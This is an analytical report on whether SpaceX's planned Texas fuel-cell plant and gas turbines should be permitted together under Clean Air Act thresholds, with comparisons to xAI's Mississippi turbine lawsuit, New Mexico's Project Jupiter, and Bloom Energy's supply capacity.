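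Regulators determine each plant's industrial grouping by the first two digits of its Standard Industrial Classification code. Code 7374 falls in group 73, business services, while power plants normally fall in group 49. SpaceX could try to separate the projects by putting the turbines in one group and the fuel cells in the other.

The fuel cells and the gas turbines are unlikely to count as separate sources on the basis of their industrial codes. When the EPA adopted the definition, it explained that a facility that mainly supports another takes the other's code. Scott reports that SpaceX plans no connection to the Texas grid, so all the electricity would go to computers on the tract, and both plants would belong to group 73. If TCEQ instead classified them by what they make, both would belong to group 49.

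The three conditions determine what belongs to a source, and a company can carry out many economically independent projects at one source. SpaceX's claim of economic independence bears on whether the turbines and fuel cells are one project or two. TCEQ therefore doesn't have to choose between the conditions and the claim, although 凤凰网科技 presents them as competing rules and says it must.

### The combined totals

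The turbines' cap of 248.86 tons and the fuel cells' 57 tons add up to about 306 tons of NOx a year. If the 244-ton figure is for the second phase, the total after the changeover would be about 301 tons.

News reports don't include the turbines' carbon monoxide emissions, but counting the turbines with the fuel cells would probably put the total over the 250-ton threshold. The fuel cells alone would emit 245 tons. To stay within the remaining 5 tons at full output, the turbines could emit no more than 0.0015 pounds per megawatt-hour. Even with catalysts that cut carbon monoxide to about 2 parts per million, they would probably emit about 0.045 pounds per megawatt-hour, or 30 times as much.

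At that rate, the first-phase turbines would emit about 147 tons of carbon monoxide a year if they ran constantly, or 80 tons if they ran 54 percent of the time. They must stay below 250 tons to count as a minor source. The particulate estimates in the next table use the EPA's standard factor for gas turbines and the test rate from the New Mexico fuel-cell application.

| Pollutant | Turbines, first phase, tons a year | Fuel cells, tons a year | Together, tons a year |
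|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 248.86 (cap) | 57 | about 306 |
| Carbon monoxide | 80 to 250 (estimate) | 245 | about 325 to 495 |
| VOCs | not reported | 188 | 250 or more if the turbines emit at least 62 |
| Particulates | 117 to 216 (estimate) | about 115 (estimate) | about 230 to 330 |

TCEQ can replace these estimates with the figures in SpaceX's registration, but the combined carbon monoxide total will almost certainly still be above 250 tons. Small errors in Bloom's emission rate would therefore not change the outcome if TCEQ counts the fuel cells and turbines together, though they matter a great deal if it counts the fuel cells alone.

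### Why one source is not enough

Under the main federal PSD rule, 40 CFR 52.21, a change at an existing minor source needs PSD review only if the change would be a major source by itself. If the turbines are an existing minor source and the fuel cells are a separate change, TCEQ compares only the fuel cells' 245 tons with the 250-ton threshold. SpaceX could then lawfully bring the site's NOx to 306 tons without PSD review.

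Texas law leads to the same result because the state's permitting rules take their PSD thresholds from a parallel federal rule for state programs, which contains the same provision.

| TCEQ's finding | What it compares with 250 tons | PSD review now | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | Each plant alone | No | Each plant has its own threshold |
| One source, two projects | The fuel cells alone | No | Any "significant" increase at the site needs review |
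| One source, one project | Turbines and fuel cells together | Yes, for both | Any "significant" increase at the site needs review |

SpaceX could use this provision only once. With the fuel cells in place, the whole site would be a major source, and TCEQ would compare the next project's emissions with the much lower "significant" amounts. At Bloom's rates, another 0.9 gigawatts of fuel cells would emit 40 tons of VOCs, and about 1.8 gigawatts would emit 100 tons of carbon monoxide. Either amount would be enough to require review. Jagran, citing the city of Starbase, describes the $24 billion as the cost of the computing facility's early stages, so SpaceX may well want more power there.

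The planned switch to 7E turbines could also need review if it happened after the fuel cells were running. The new turbines might add 244 tons of NOx, far above the 40 tons that count as significant. SpaceX could subtract the emissions of the turbines it removed, but generally only what they had actually emitted, which would be small if they had run lightly. SpaceX would answer that TCEQ approved both turbine phases before it approved any fuel cells.

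Another part of the federal rule stops companies from avoiding review by accepting a strict limit and loosening it later. If SpaceX later asked for a higher NOx cap, and only that change made the turbines a major source, TCEQ would have to review them as if SpaceX had not yet built them.

The finding that the turbines and fuel cells are one source but two projects also depends on treating the turbines as an existing source. SpaceX applied for the fuel cells three days before TCEQ approved the turbines, while it was still installing the turbines. Opponents could argue that SpaceX was seeking permission for one new plant in two parts, rather than changing an existing plant. SpaceX would probably reply that the turbines will have a permit, and may be running, before it installs any fuel cells. The rule's wording does not clearly support either side.

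### The EPA's test for one project

Companies have a reason to divide a large project into pieces that each stay below a threshold. Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality planning office, calls this "Lego-style permitting", according to 凤凰网科技.

The EPA set out its current test for combining changes in a Federal Register notice in January 2009. Under the test, regulators should combine changes that are "substantially related", meaning connected technically or economically. Two changes can meet the test if one would lose much of its benefit without the other, even if it would still have some use alone.

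Under the notice, two changes aren't one project merely because they happen close together or because both serve the plant's general purpose. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, though evidence can overcome that presumption. It doesn't presume that changes less than three years apart are one project.

The EPA suspended the 2009 notice within weeks, after the Natural Resources Defense Council asked it to reconsider, and proposed withdrawing the test in 2010. In November 2018, the EPA issued a second notice that kept the test and put it into effect. States with their own federally approved programs, including Texas, don't have to adopt the test. TechCrunch traced SpaceX's argument to the Federal Register, probably meaning these two notices.

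The EPA wrote the test mainly for changes at plants that are already major, so it fits the Brownsville site imperfectly. Older guidance deals more directly with minor permits. In 1993 the EPA examined a series of permits for a 3M research center in Maplewood, Minnesota. It listed several signs that a company is avoiding review:

- It applies for more than one minor permit within a short period.
- Its funding applications describe a larger project.
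- Its forecasts of demand or production assume the combined capacity.
- Its representatives describe the plans publicly as one operation.

The EPA also said regulators should consider the economic realities of the projects together. Guidance from 1989 on limiting emissions contains similar advice about permits that don't reflect how a company intends to run a plant.

Under the *Texas Administrative Code*, a project that is a new major source can't use a standard permit, and a company may not use "artificial limitations" to avoid the ordinary permit requirement. TCEQ could apply these rules without relying on the EPA's test.

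Courts have seldom ruled on how to identify a divided project, so most of the precedents are EPA letters and notices. A federal judge would have more freedom to depart from them now than when the EPA wrote them, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

### The case for two projects

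SpaceX describes the turbine and fuel-cell projects as economically independent, which would mean that each is worth building even if the other fails. TechCrunch's account of a separate data center for each plant supports this claim, because the two buildings could have different customers, opening dates and useful lives.

The turbines in the registration also make up a complete project without the fuel cells. SpaceX listed both temporary and permanent equipment, with about the same capacity in each phase. It would not need eight permanent turbines if it planned to use turbines only until the fuel cells arrived. The fuel cells would have nearly six times the turbines' capacity, so their value doesn't obviously depend on the turbines' 700 megawatts.

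The EPA has also ruled out some weak connections as grounds for treating changes as one project, which helps SpaceX. Neither the short interval between the two applications nor the fact that both plants would run computers for the same company is enough. The EPA's example of unrelated changes is a plant that makes two products on production lines that share no equipment. Two data centers with separate power plants would fit that description well if they had separate wires, pipes and controls.

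There is also a practical argument for counting the two as separate sources. The turbines had a full plan and a permit application before SpaceX applied for the fuel cells. If every later project reopened the permits of earlier ones, a company could never be sure it had permission to operate.

### The case for one project

Opponents can start with SpaceX's request for a Cameron County tax break, which covered the data center and a gas power plant together. Garcia also describes a possible agreement with the city of Starbase for "the data center and power plant project". If SpaceX's financial case for that agreement includes both the fuel cells and the turbines, the company will have difficulty arguing to TCEQ that the two are economically separate.

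The timing also looks bad for SpaceX, though it isn't enough by itself. The two applications came 66 days apart, and SpaceX must have been planning the fuel cells for some of that time, because a 4.3-gigawatt project with a single supplier takes months of engineering and negotiation. Internal plans from September could show whether SpaceX was already designing one power system when it registered the turbines.

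Economic independence would not be enough to keep the projects separate if the plants were technically connected. The turbines could serve as reserves for the fuel cells, carrying some of the load when fuel cells were out of service or providing power to start cold units. SpaceX could then install fewer spare fuel cells. Under the EPA's test, that kind of benefit could make the projects substantially related even if each could run alone.

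The turbines might also power the first Starmind computers while SpaceX waits for fuel cells. Scott, citing SpaceX's May IPO filings, reports that the company started its first computing cluster in Memphis in 122 days. A company building that quickly would be tempted to use any available turbine. If the turbines powered Starmind for even a year, opponents could say SpaceX had split a temporary power supply from its permanent replacement.

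The registration did not say that the turbines would serve any data center, so the claim of two customers is less convincing than if SpaceX had made it in September. The emissions in both applications are also just below a threshold, the turbines' by 1.14 tons of NOx and the fuel cells' by about 5 tons of carbon monoxide. Two such narrow margins on the same tract give TCEQ a good reason to ask for the engineering plans.

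VoltaGrid, which builds the power plant for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, instead has one permit for its whole plant. It first received a permit for 210 engines with 709 megawatts of capacity. On 19 November it received another for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, which replaced the first, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). But VoltaGrid was expanding a single plant with the same kind of equipment, so its example doesn't prove that SpaceX must put its fuel cells and turbines under one permit.

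Two environmental groups have sued VoltaGrid and the data center developer Vantage in federal court, according to Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*. They accuse the companies of using fast-track permits meant for minor polluters. The case may test the Texas rules, and a ruling on how to count generators at a data center could affect SpaceX even though its equipment is different.

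### The facts that would decide it

Most of the evidence TCEQ needs would be in ordinary engineering and financial documents. The most useful document would be an electrical diagram of the whole tract. If one set of switches could send turbine power to either data center, the projects would be hard to treat as separate sources.

| Fact | Would suggest one project | Would suggest two | What is public |
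|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Both plants feed one network, or can back each other up | Separate networks with no link | SpaceX plans no grid connection |
| Gas supply | One new pipeline, sized and paid for to serve both | Separate contracts and lines | SpaceX has announced no supplier |
| Customers | Turbines run Starmind computers, even temporarily | Each plant serves only its own data center | TechCrunch describes two data centers |
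| Financing | One budget, loan or tax agreement depends on both | Separate approvals, with each project profitable alone | $24 billion project with one proposed Starbase tax agreement |
| Timing | One construction schedule, with fuel cells replacing turbines | Either could go ahead if SpaceX canceled the other | Applications 66 days apart and no dates for the turbines |
| Batteries and controls | One system balances both plants | Separate systems | $250 million of Tesla batteries reported for the site |

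A shared fence or access road would be little evidence that the projects depend on each other. A shared gas pipeline would be stronger evidence if SpaceX could afford it only by building both plants. Batteries that smooth the demand of both data centers would be a direct technical connection between the projects.

On the public evidence, SpaceX has a reasonable legal argument but hasn't supported it with enough facts. TCEQ could fairly accept the argument if the two power systems were separate, but opponents would have the better case if the systems shared equipment important to either plant's operation. TCEQ could also make separation a permit condition, for example by prohibiting electrical links between the plants and barring SpaceX from using the turbines to power Starmind. That would limit SpaceX's options during an equipment failure, so its willingness to accept the condition would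 be useful evidence of whether the plants are separate.

### Limits that would avoid the dispute

SpaceX could also accept limits that kept the two plants' combined emissions of each pollutant below 250 tons. This would be fairly easy for NOx. With the fuel cells at 57 tons, SpaceX would have to lower the turbine cap from 248.86 tons to just under 193.

Carbon monoxide would require a larger cut in generation. If SpaceX limited the fuel cells to 80 percent of their maximum annual generation, they would emit 196 tons at Bloom's rate, leaving just under 54 tons for the turbines. At 0.045 pounds per megawatt-hour, the turbines could then generate about 2.4 million megawatt-hours a year, or 37 percent of the first phase's maximum. Together, the two plants would still average about 3.7 gigawatts.

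The limits would have to cap generation or operating hours and be backed by carbon monoxide tests. SpaceX could avoid most of the lost output by removing turbines as fuel cells came online. But the registration includes eight permanent turbines, and giving those up would leave the second data center without its planned power supply.

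## What happened with similar projects in Mississippi and New Mexico

SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, has powered data centers in Memphis with gas turbines that had no air permits. In October 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that such turbines were not exempt from the permit requirement. The closest match to the Starbase fuel cell plan is Project Jupiter, a data center complex in New Mexico whose developer dropped its plans for gas turbines and applied to install Bloom's fuel cells instead. As of early November, the finished buildings there had no power, and the state had not decided on the permit.

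### Memphis

xAI opened Colossus, its first large data center, in Memphis in 2024, and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, says xAI ran at least 35 turbines at the site without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave an xAI affiliate a permit for 15 turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a local group appealed. The county's Air Pollution Control Board voted six to one that December to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline of the dispute. By then xAI had moved on to a larger site across the state line.

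### How 18 turbines in Southaven became 69

In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that it could run turbines without an air permit in Southaven, which borders Memphis. MDEQ reasoned that the turbines were "mobile", because they sat on trailers, and "temporary", because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech began installing them on 1 August to power a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, according to the lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

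MDEQ set no limit on the number of turbines. In May 2026, it said xAI did not have to tell it about new ones, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). The public learned how many there were from several sources.

| Date | Turbines | Where the number appeared |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | Local reporting |
| December 2025 | 27 | The NAACP's complaint, filed in April 2026 |
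| May 2026 | 46 | Local reporting |
| June 2026 | 57 | Coverage of the lawsuit |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails |
| 30 July 2026 | 69 | An MDEQ order |

Stanciuc (2026) reported the count from the emails in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. The number was less surprising than the headline suggests, because Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) had given 57 a month earlier.

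Counting turbines does not show which ones are running. Journalists at Floodlight identified the running turbines in late January by flying a drone over the plant with a thermal camera, which shows hot exhaust clearly (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). The evidence that the plant had grown beyond its informal exemption therefore came mostly from outsiders, although MDEQ could have asked xAI for a monthly count.

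The NAACP's lawyers say the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, 500 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particulates and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, says on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

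These totals assume the turbines run constantly, so actual emissions may be lower. The NOx total is nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. Across the turbines' 495 megawatts of capacity, it works out to about 0.78 pounds per megawatt-hour, more than five times the stricter limit in Texas's standard permit.

The plaintiffs' emissions estimates have since increased as the plant has expanded. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* lists alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The formaldehyde estimate is about two and a half times the earlier one, roughly in line with the increase from 27 turbines to 69.

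### The lawsuit and xAI's defense

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. The group asked the court to stop the turbines, order the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. People living near the plant filed their own complaint in June.

xAI argued that it had relied on MDEQ's advice and that its trailer-mounted turbines were mobile sources, which don't need this kind of permit. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional.

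The reliance argument has some force. xAI had asked the responsible agency, or at least heard from it, before installing anything, and a company should normally be able to trust the answer. But MDEQ had exempted the turbines only if they were both mobile and temporary, and xAI kept adding to what was in effect a power station.

The argument about trailers depends on a federal exemption for portable "nonroad engines". The NAACP's lawyers say the exemption covers much smaller machines, and that under federal rules a turbine can be stationary even when mounted on a vehicle. The EPA took a similar position on 15 January 2026, when it finalized new emission standards for stationary turbines. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that this rule seems to conflict with the federal government's position in the case.

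The Justice Department had asked to join the lawsuit to end it. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, supported dismissal. The government cited national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI told the federal appeals court for the region that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

The government also relied on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about its power to dismiss certain fraud suits that private citizens bring on its behalf. The NAACP replied that the Clean Air Act is worded differently. The district court rejected the government's request on 19 October.

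### The judge's reasons

On 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She made three main findings:

- The Clean Air Act gives the NAACP the right to sue.
- The turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, which adopts the relevant federal definitions.
- Citizen suits don't take over the president's power to enforce the law, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

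Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of the agency's view, but held that the court did not have to follow it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

The case continues, and Brown has not yet ruled that xAI broke the law. But her finding on mobile sources removes the company's main reason for having no permit. MDEQ's advice could still matter if the court sets a penalty, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply.

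The penalty would also depend on how the court counts violations. One violation lasting a year could cost at most about $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, though courts rarely impose the maximum.

### Removing the turbines

On 30 July, MDEQ and xAI agreed on a schedule for retiring all 69 turbines. The first had to stop on 18 August 2026 and the last must stop by 14 July 2027. The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*).

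MDEQ let 13 temporary turbines run past the 12-month limit on which it had based the exemption, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for the extra time because supply problems were delaying the 41 permanent turbines that would replace them. The company says it is rapidly removing the temporary turbines as it brings its permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant into service. It also says it is investing in emission controls for the temporary turbines and spending millions of dollars on quieter equipment and sound walls.

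The permanent turbines do have a permit, which Mississippi's Permit Board approved in March and upheld after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). Opponents' lawsuit over the temporary turbines is continuing, but they have so far failed to stop the permanent plant.

Separately, Mississippi regulators say SpaceXAI, as the division is now called, could face $6.1 million in fines for alleged water permit violations at its Southaven data center facilities, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). They allege that a subsidiary started construction without the permits. The company is cooperating to resolve the matter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*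 (2026).

*SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a penalty rate of $25,000 a day and reports that the company wants a single settlement. At that rate, a $6.1 million fine equals 244 days of violations, possibly spread over more than one site. The fine would be about 0.03 percent of the $24 billion that SpaceX plans to spend near Brownsville, so it would not make a company wait for a permit if waiting delayed a data center by even a few weeks.

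### Project Jupiter's switch to fuel cells

Project Jupiter is a data center complex for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developers first planned to generate power with gas turbines at two plants, called the East and West Microgrids. After those plans drew more than 7,000 public comments, the developers withdrew the applications for those plants and submitted a new one for Bloom fuel cells, according to *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* (2026) by Elaine Cimino, who directs a community group that opposes the project.

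The draft permit for the new 2.46-gigawatt plant would allow 37 tons of NOx, 124 tons of VOCs and 161 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Running constantly, new combined-cycle gas turbines with the same total capacity and good catalysts would emit roughly 540 tons of NOx a year, and turbines at Texas's limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour would emit about 1,500. These are estimates for typical equipment, not totals from the withdrawn applications. Carbon monoxide would fall less, from about 320 tons a year with the combined-cycle turbines to 161.

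The next table shows annual emissions per unit of capacity, so that plants of different sizes can be compared fairly. The Southaven column uses the NAACP's figures for the first 27 turbines.

| Pollutant | Southaven turbines, pounds per megawatt | Project Jupiter fuel cells, pounds per megawatt | SpaceX's Texas fuel cells, pounds per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | about 6,870 | 30 | 27 |
| Carbon monoxide | about 2,020 | 131 | 114 |
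| VOCs | not given | 101 | 87 |

SpaceX's fuel cells look about 13 percent cleaner than Project Jupiter's only because SpaceX left out the 15 percent safety margin that Project Jupiter's consultants added. Project Jupiter could include the margin because its carbon monoxide total would still be far below 250 tons. With the same margin, SpaceX could build at most about 3.8 gigawatts and stay below that threshold, half a gigawatt less than it wants.

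### What opponents say about the fuel cells

Cimino argues that the project would still depend on natural gas after replacing turbines with fuel cells, and would emit about 10 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That total is plausible, since the plant would emit about 9 million tons of carbon dioxide a year at the rate Bloom lists for worn cells, or 10.3 million with a 15 percent margin.

Whether the fuel cells are an improvement depends on what the developers would do without them. Cimino says the state should judge the emissions by their size, not by whether the fuel cells are cleaner than another fossil fuel plant. That is reasonable if refusing the permit would stop the data center or lead the developers to use solar power and batteries. If they would go back to turbines, the fuel cells would prevent a large amount of NOx pollution in the area.

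The plant would also need about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output. Cimino warns that a permit would commit the region to decades of gas use and to the supply lines and other infrastructure it requires. Ceballos (2026) makes a similar argument in *Project Jupiter in New Mexico*, written for the environmental group Earthworks after a protest outside the state environment department. Owners seldom abandon a plant that cost billions of dollars, although an air permit doesn't oblige them to keep burning gas.

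Cimino also objects to the project's water use, but most of the water would go to cooling the computers, whatever powered them. More broadly, Cimino complains that the state examines water rights, utilities, public financing and air pollution in separate proceedings, so no agency adds up the effects of the whole project. The same is true in Texas, where TCEQ would add up only air emissions even if it counted SpaceX's turbines and fuel cells together.

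In October emails, New Mexico Environment Department employees noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Concentrations depend on stack heights and layout as well as emissions, so they can double even if a plant's emissions don't.

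The doubling of the estimate shows that the results are sensitive to the assumptions, and the department should explain the change before issuing a permit. A doubled estimate can still be within the legal limits, and the department's earlier modeling had predicted no violation.

### A permit that has taken longer than the buildings

In July the New Mexico Environment Department decided to hold a public hearing on Project Jupiter's air quality permit because of strong public interest (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). The New Mexico Supreme Court then halted the permit process on 23 August (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). The court refused Project Jupiter's request to resume part of the process (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*).

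The pause lasted 25 days. On 17 September the justices voted unanimously to lift it and rejected two legal challenges to the project (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

Opponents and officials then disagreed over the schedule. *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about it. Within a week, the department and the developers jointly asked to postpone the hearing. According to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026), the developers had not wanted a delay before, and they asked for this one even though their finished buildings had no power.

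By then, four months had passed since public comments closed on 6 July. The court's pause accounted for less than one month of that time. The rest went to ordinary preparation for a contested hearing on a very large plant, while the modeling was still changing.

### How far Mississippi's experience applies to Texas

The Southaven exemption for nonroad engines doesn't cover SpaceX's fuel cells, because federal rules define a nonroad engine as an internal combustion engine and fuel cells produce power without combustion. SpaceX also applied for the fuel-cell permit before installing any units, as the law requires.

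The Southaven case applies more directly to the Boca Chica turbines, which SpaceX began installing before TCEQ approved them. Since 16 November, those turbines have had a state approval that lists the equipment and caps NOx emissions, which the Southaven turbines never had. If SpaceX added dozens of turbines near Brownsville, as xAI did in Southaven, it would have to ask TCEQ for approval again or visibly violate its permit.

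If the Boca Chica turbines emitted as much formaldehyde per megawatt as the NAACP alleges the Southaven turbines do, the first phase could emit about 29 tons a year, nearly three times the 10-ton federal threshold for a single hazardous pollutant. Catalysts can remove much of it, so TCEQ's file should show how much the exhaust treatment would remove.

Judge Brown's ruling doesn't bind judges in Texas, and her finding on mobile sources interprets Mississippi's air plan. But both states are in the Fifth Circuit, so if that appeals court decides whether citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional, its decision will bind federal judges in Texas too. That decision could protect or end neighbors' main way to enforce SpaceX's permits.

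Brown also declined to defer to a state agency that had told a company it needed no permit. If TCEQ approved the fuel cells as a minor source, opponents who believed the plant was a major source could use the same reasoning. SpaceX would have a better defense than in Mississippi, because it would hold a formal permit.

It could also cite *CleanCOALition v. TXU Power* (2008), a case about a Texas coal plant. The Fifth Circuit held that citizens can't sue under the Clean Air Act before construction if the plant has a permit or is in the process of getting one. Opponents would answer that a major source can't rely on a minor permit.

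When xAI's permanent equipment in Southaven was late, the company kept temporary turbines running, and the regulator extended the deadline. If Bloom delivered the Texas fuel cells late, SpaceX would have the same reason to power its Starmind computers with the Boca Chica turbines. Doing so would undermine its claim that the two power plants are independent projects.

### How far New Mexico's experience applies to Texas

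Project Jupiter is the better comparison for the equipment, but a poor one for how long a Texas permit will take. New Mexico's long delays came from a public hearing and court challenges to the permit process, and a Texas standard permit involves no hearing. A case-by-case or PSD review would make the Texas process more like New Mexico's.

TCEQ can still use New Mexico's files in its review. It could ask SpaceX to explain each place where its calculations are less cautious than Project Jupiter's, starting with the missing safety margin. The doubled concentrations are also a reason to ask for modeling at Brownsville, which the standard permit doesn't require.

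Project Jupiter can't yet show how well the fuel cells would work, because its plant is not running.

SpaceX could end up with unpowered buildings, like those in New Mexico, if it built its data center quickly and TCEQ then required a fuller review. It would be better placed than Project Jupiter's developers, though, because it already has approval for about 750 megawatts of turbines on the same tract.

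## Whether Bloom can supply the fuel cells, and what they would cost

SpaceX has no confirmed contract for the fuel cells, and an air permit would not require it to buy any. If it does order all 4.3 gigawatts, Bloom would probably need until 2028 or 2029 to deliver them, and the installed plant would cost roughly $15 billion to $17 billion. The announced $24 billion would not be enough to also pay for the buildings and AI chips needed to use that much power.

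### What the share price shows

Bloom's shares rose 18 percent on 30 November, the day Bloomberg reported the filing, and jumped again the next morning, according to 中财网's *SpaceX拟用Bloom燃料电池 AI数据中心订单提振股价* (2026). The rise shows only what investors expected. If the shares started near $200, where they traded after Bloom's October results, the first day's gain added about $10 billion to the company's value. Bloom is unlikely to earn that much profit on this order, so investors were probably expecting later orders too.

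Bloom's next balance sheet may offer better evidence of an order, because customers often pay deposits on large purchases. Bloom held about $445 million in customer deposits and other advance payments at the end of June, up from $144 million six months earlier (Bloom Energy, 2026). A 10 percent deposit on SpaceX's fuel cells would add more than $1 billion to that total.

### How much Bloom makes now

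According to Сизов, Bloom senior vice president Bill Thayer said this year that the company would be making 4 to 5 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, about twice its present rate. That implies Bloom now makes 2 to 2.5 gigawatts a year, so the 4.3 gigawatts SpaceX wants is about two years of present production.

Bloom's sales suggest that it ships less than that. The clearest public price comes from American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility, which disclosed in January 2026 that it would pay about $2.65 billion for a substantial part of a 900-megawatt option. That is about $3,000 per kilowatt, or more if AEP took much less than the full 900 megawatts. The table divides Bloom's equipment revenue by that price. The 2025 revenue comes from Bloom Energy's annual results (2026).

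| Period | Equipment revenue | Shipments at $3,000 per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.53 billion | 0.51 GW |
| January to March 2026 | $0.65 billion | 0.22 GW |
| April to June 2026 | $0.94 billion | 0.31 GW |
| July to September 2026 | about $1.07 billion | 0.36 GW |

The latest quarter is equivalent to about 1.4 gigawatts a year. Thayer may have been describing how fast the factories can run, which is usually faster than deliveries. Shipments are also still growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Bloom forecasts revenue of $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion for 2026, which implies $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in the final quarter. Alternatively, Bloom may charge most customers much less than it charges AEP. If it already shipped 2.25 gigawatts a year, its average price would be about $1,900 per kilowatt.

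Bloom has spent enough on its factories to make Thayer's forecast believable. In 2025 it planned to double its capacity from 1 to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026 for about $100 million, according to the investment site I/O Fund. It then spent $231 million on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, mostly to expand its plants in Fremont, California, and Newark, Delaware. The figure is from 董's *“晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%*, a Chinese report on Bloom's October earnings call. At the cost in the 2025 plan, $231 million would add more than 2 gigawatts of yearly capacity. But new production lines take time to reach full speed, and Bloom's finance chief warned that start-up costs would reduce profit margins in 2027.

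The German article *Musks Stromhunger* (2026) says SpaceX's plan calls for almost three times the capacity Bloom has installed worldwide. That comparison probably uses a figure of 1.5 gigawatts that was already circulating in 2025. Bloom's revenue suggests that it has shipped another 1.1 gigawatts since October 2025, which would bring the total to 2.6 gigawatts and make SpaceX's order about 1.7 times that amount.

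### Customers already in line

Several large customers have a claim on the same production.

| Customer | Date | Size | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | November 2024, enlarged January 2026 | up to 1 GW | Bought 100 MW, then a substantial part of the other 900 |
| Oracle | April 2026 | up to 2.8 GW | 1.2 GW contracted for 2026 and 2027 |
| NTT Data | reported by late 2026 | 900 MW | Terms not public |
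| SpaceX | November 2026 | about 4.3 GW | Permit application only |

The Oracle figures are from Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers (2)* (2026). The three customers other than SpaceX could take up to 4.7 gigawatts, and SpaceX would nearly double that. The list is incomplete, because Bloom also sells to Nebius, which rents out AI computing, and to hospitals, factories and shops.

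Only about $6 billion of Bloom's reported $20 billion backlog was for equipment at the end of 2025, according to Bloom Energy. That would buy about 2 gigawatts of fuel cells at AEP's price, compared with almost 7 gigawatts if the whole backlog were for equipment. Most of the rest is for servicing fuel cells over many years. Bloom's founder and chief executive, KR Sridhar, said in October that the backlog was growing faster than revenue, so the equipment part is probably larger now. SpaceX's order would be worth about $13 billion, more than twice the equipment backlog at the end of 2025.

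Bloom also has a financing agreement with Brookfield, an infrastructure investor that raised its commitment from $5 billion to $25 billion in June. The money would help customers pay for fuel cells, but the commitment isn't an order for any.

### When the last unit could arrive

The delivery date depends mainly on how much of Bloom's output SpaceX gets. The next table assumes that deliveries start in January 2027. In the middle columns, Bloom's production rises steadily from 2.25 to 4.5 gigawatts a year during 2027, the midpoint of Thayer's forecast, and then stays there. In the last column, it stays at 2.25.

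| SpaceX's share of production | Delivered by end of 2027 | All 4.3 GW delivered | All delivered if production doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.8 GW | January 2031 | August 2034 |
| 50 percent | 1.7 GW | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| 75 percent | 2.5 GW | July 2028 | July 2029 |

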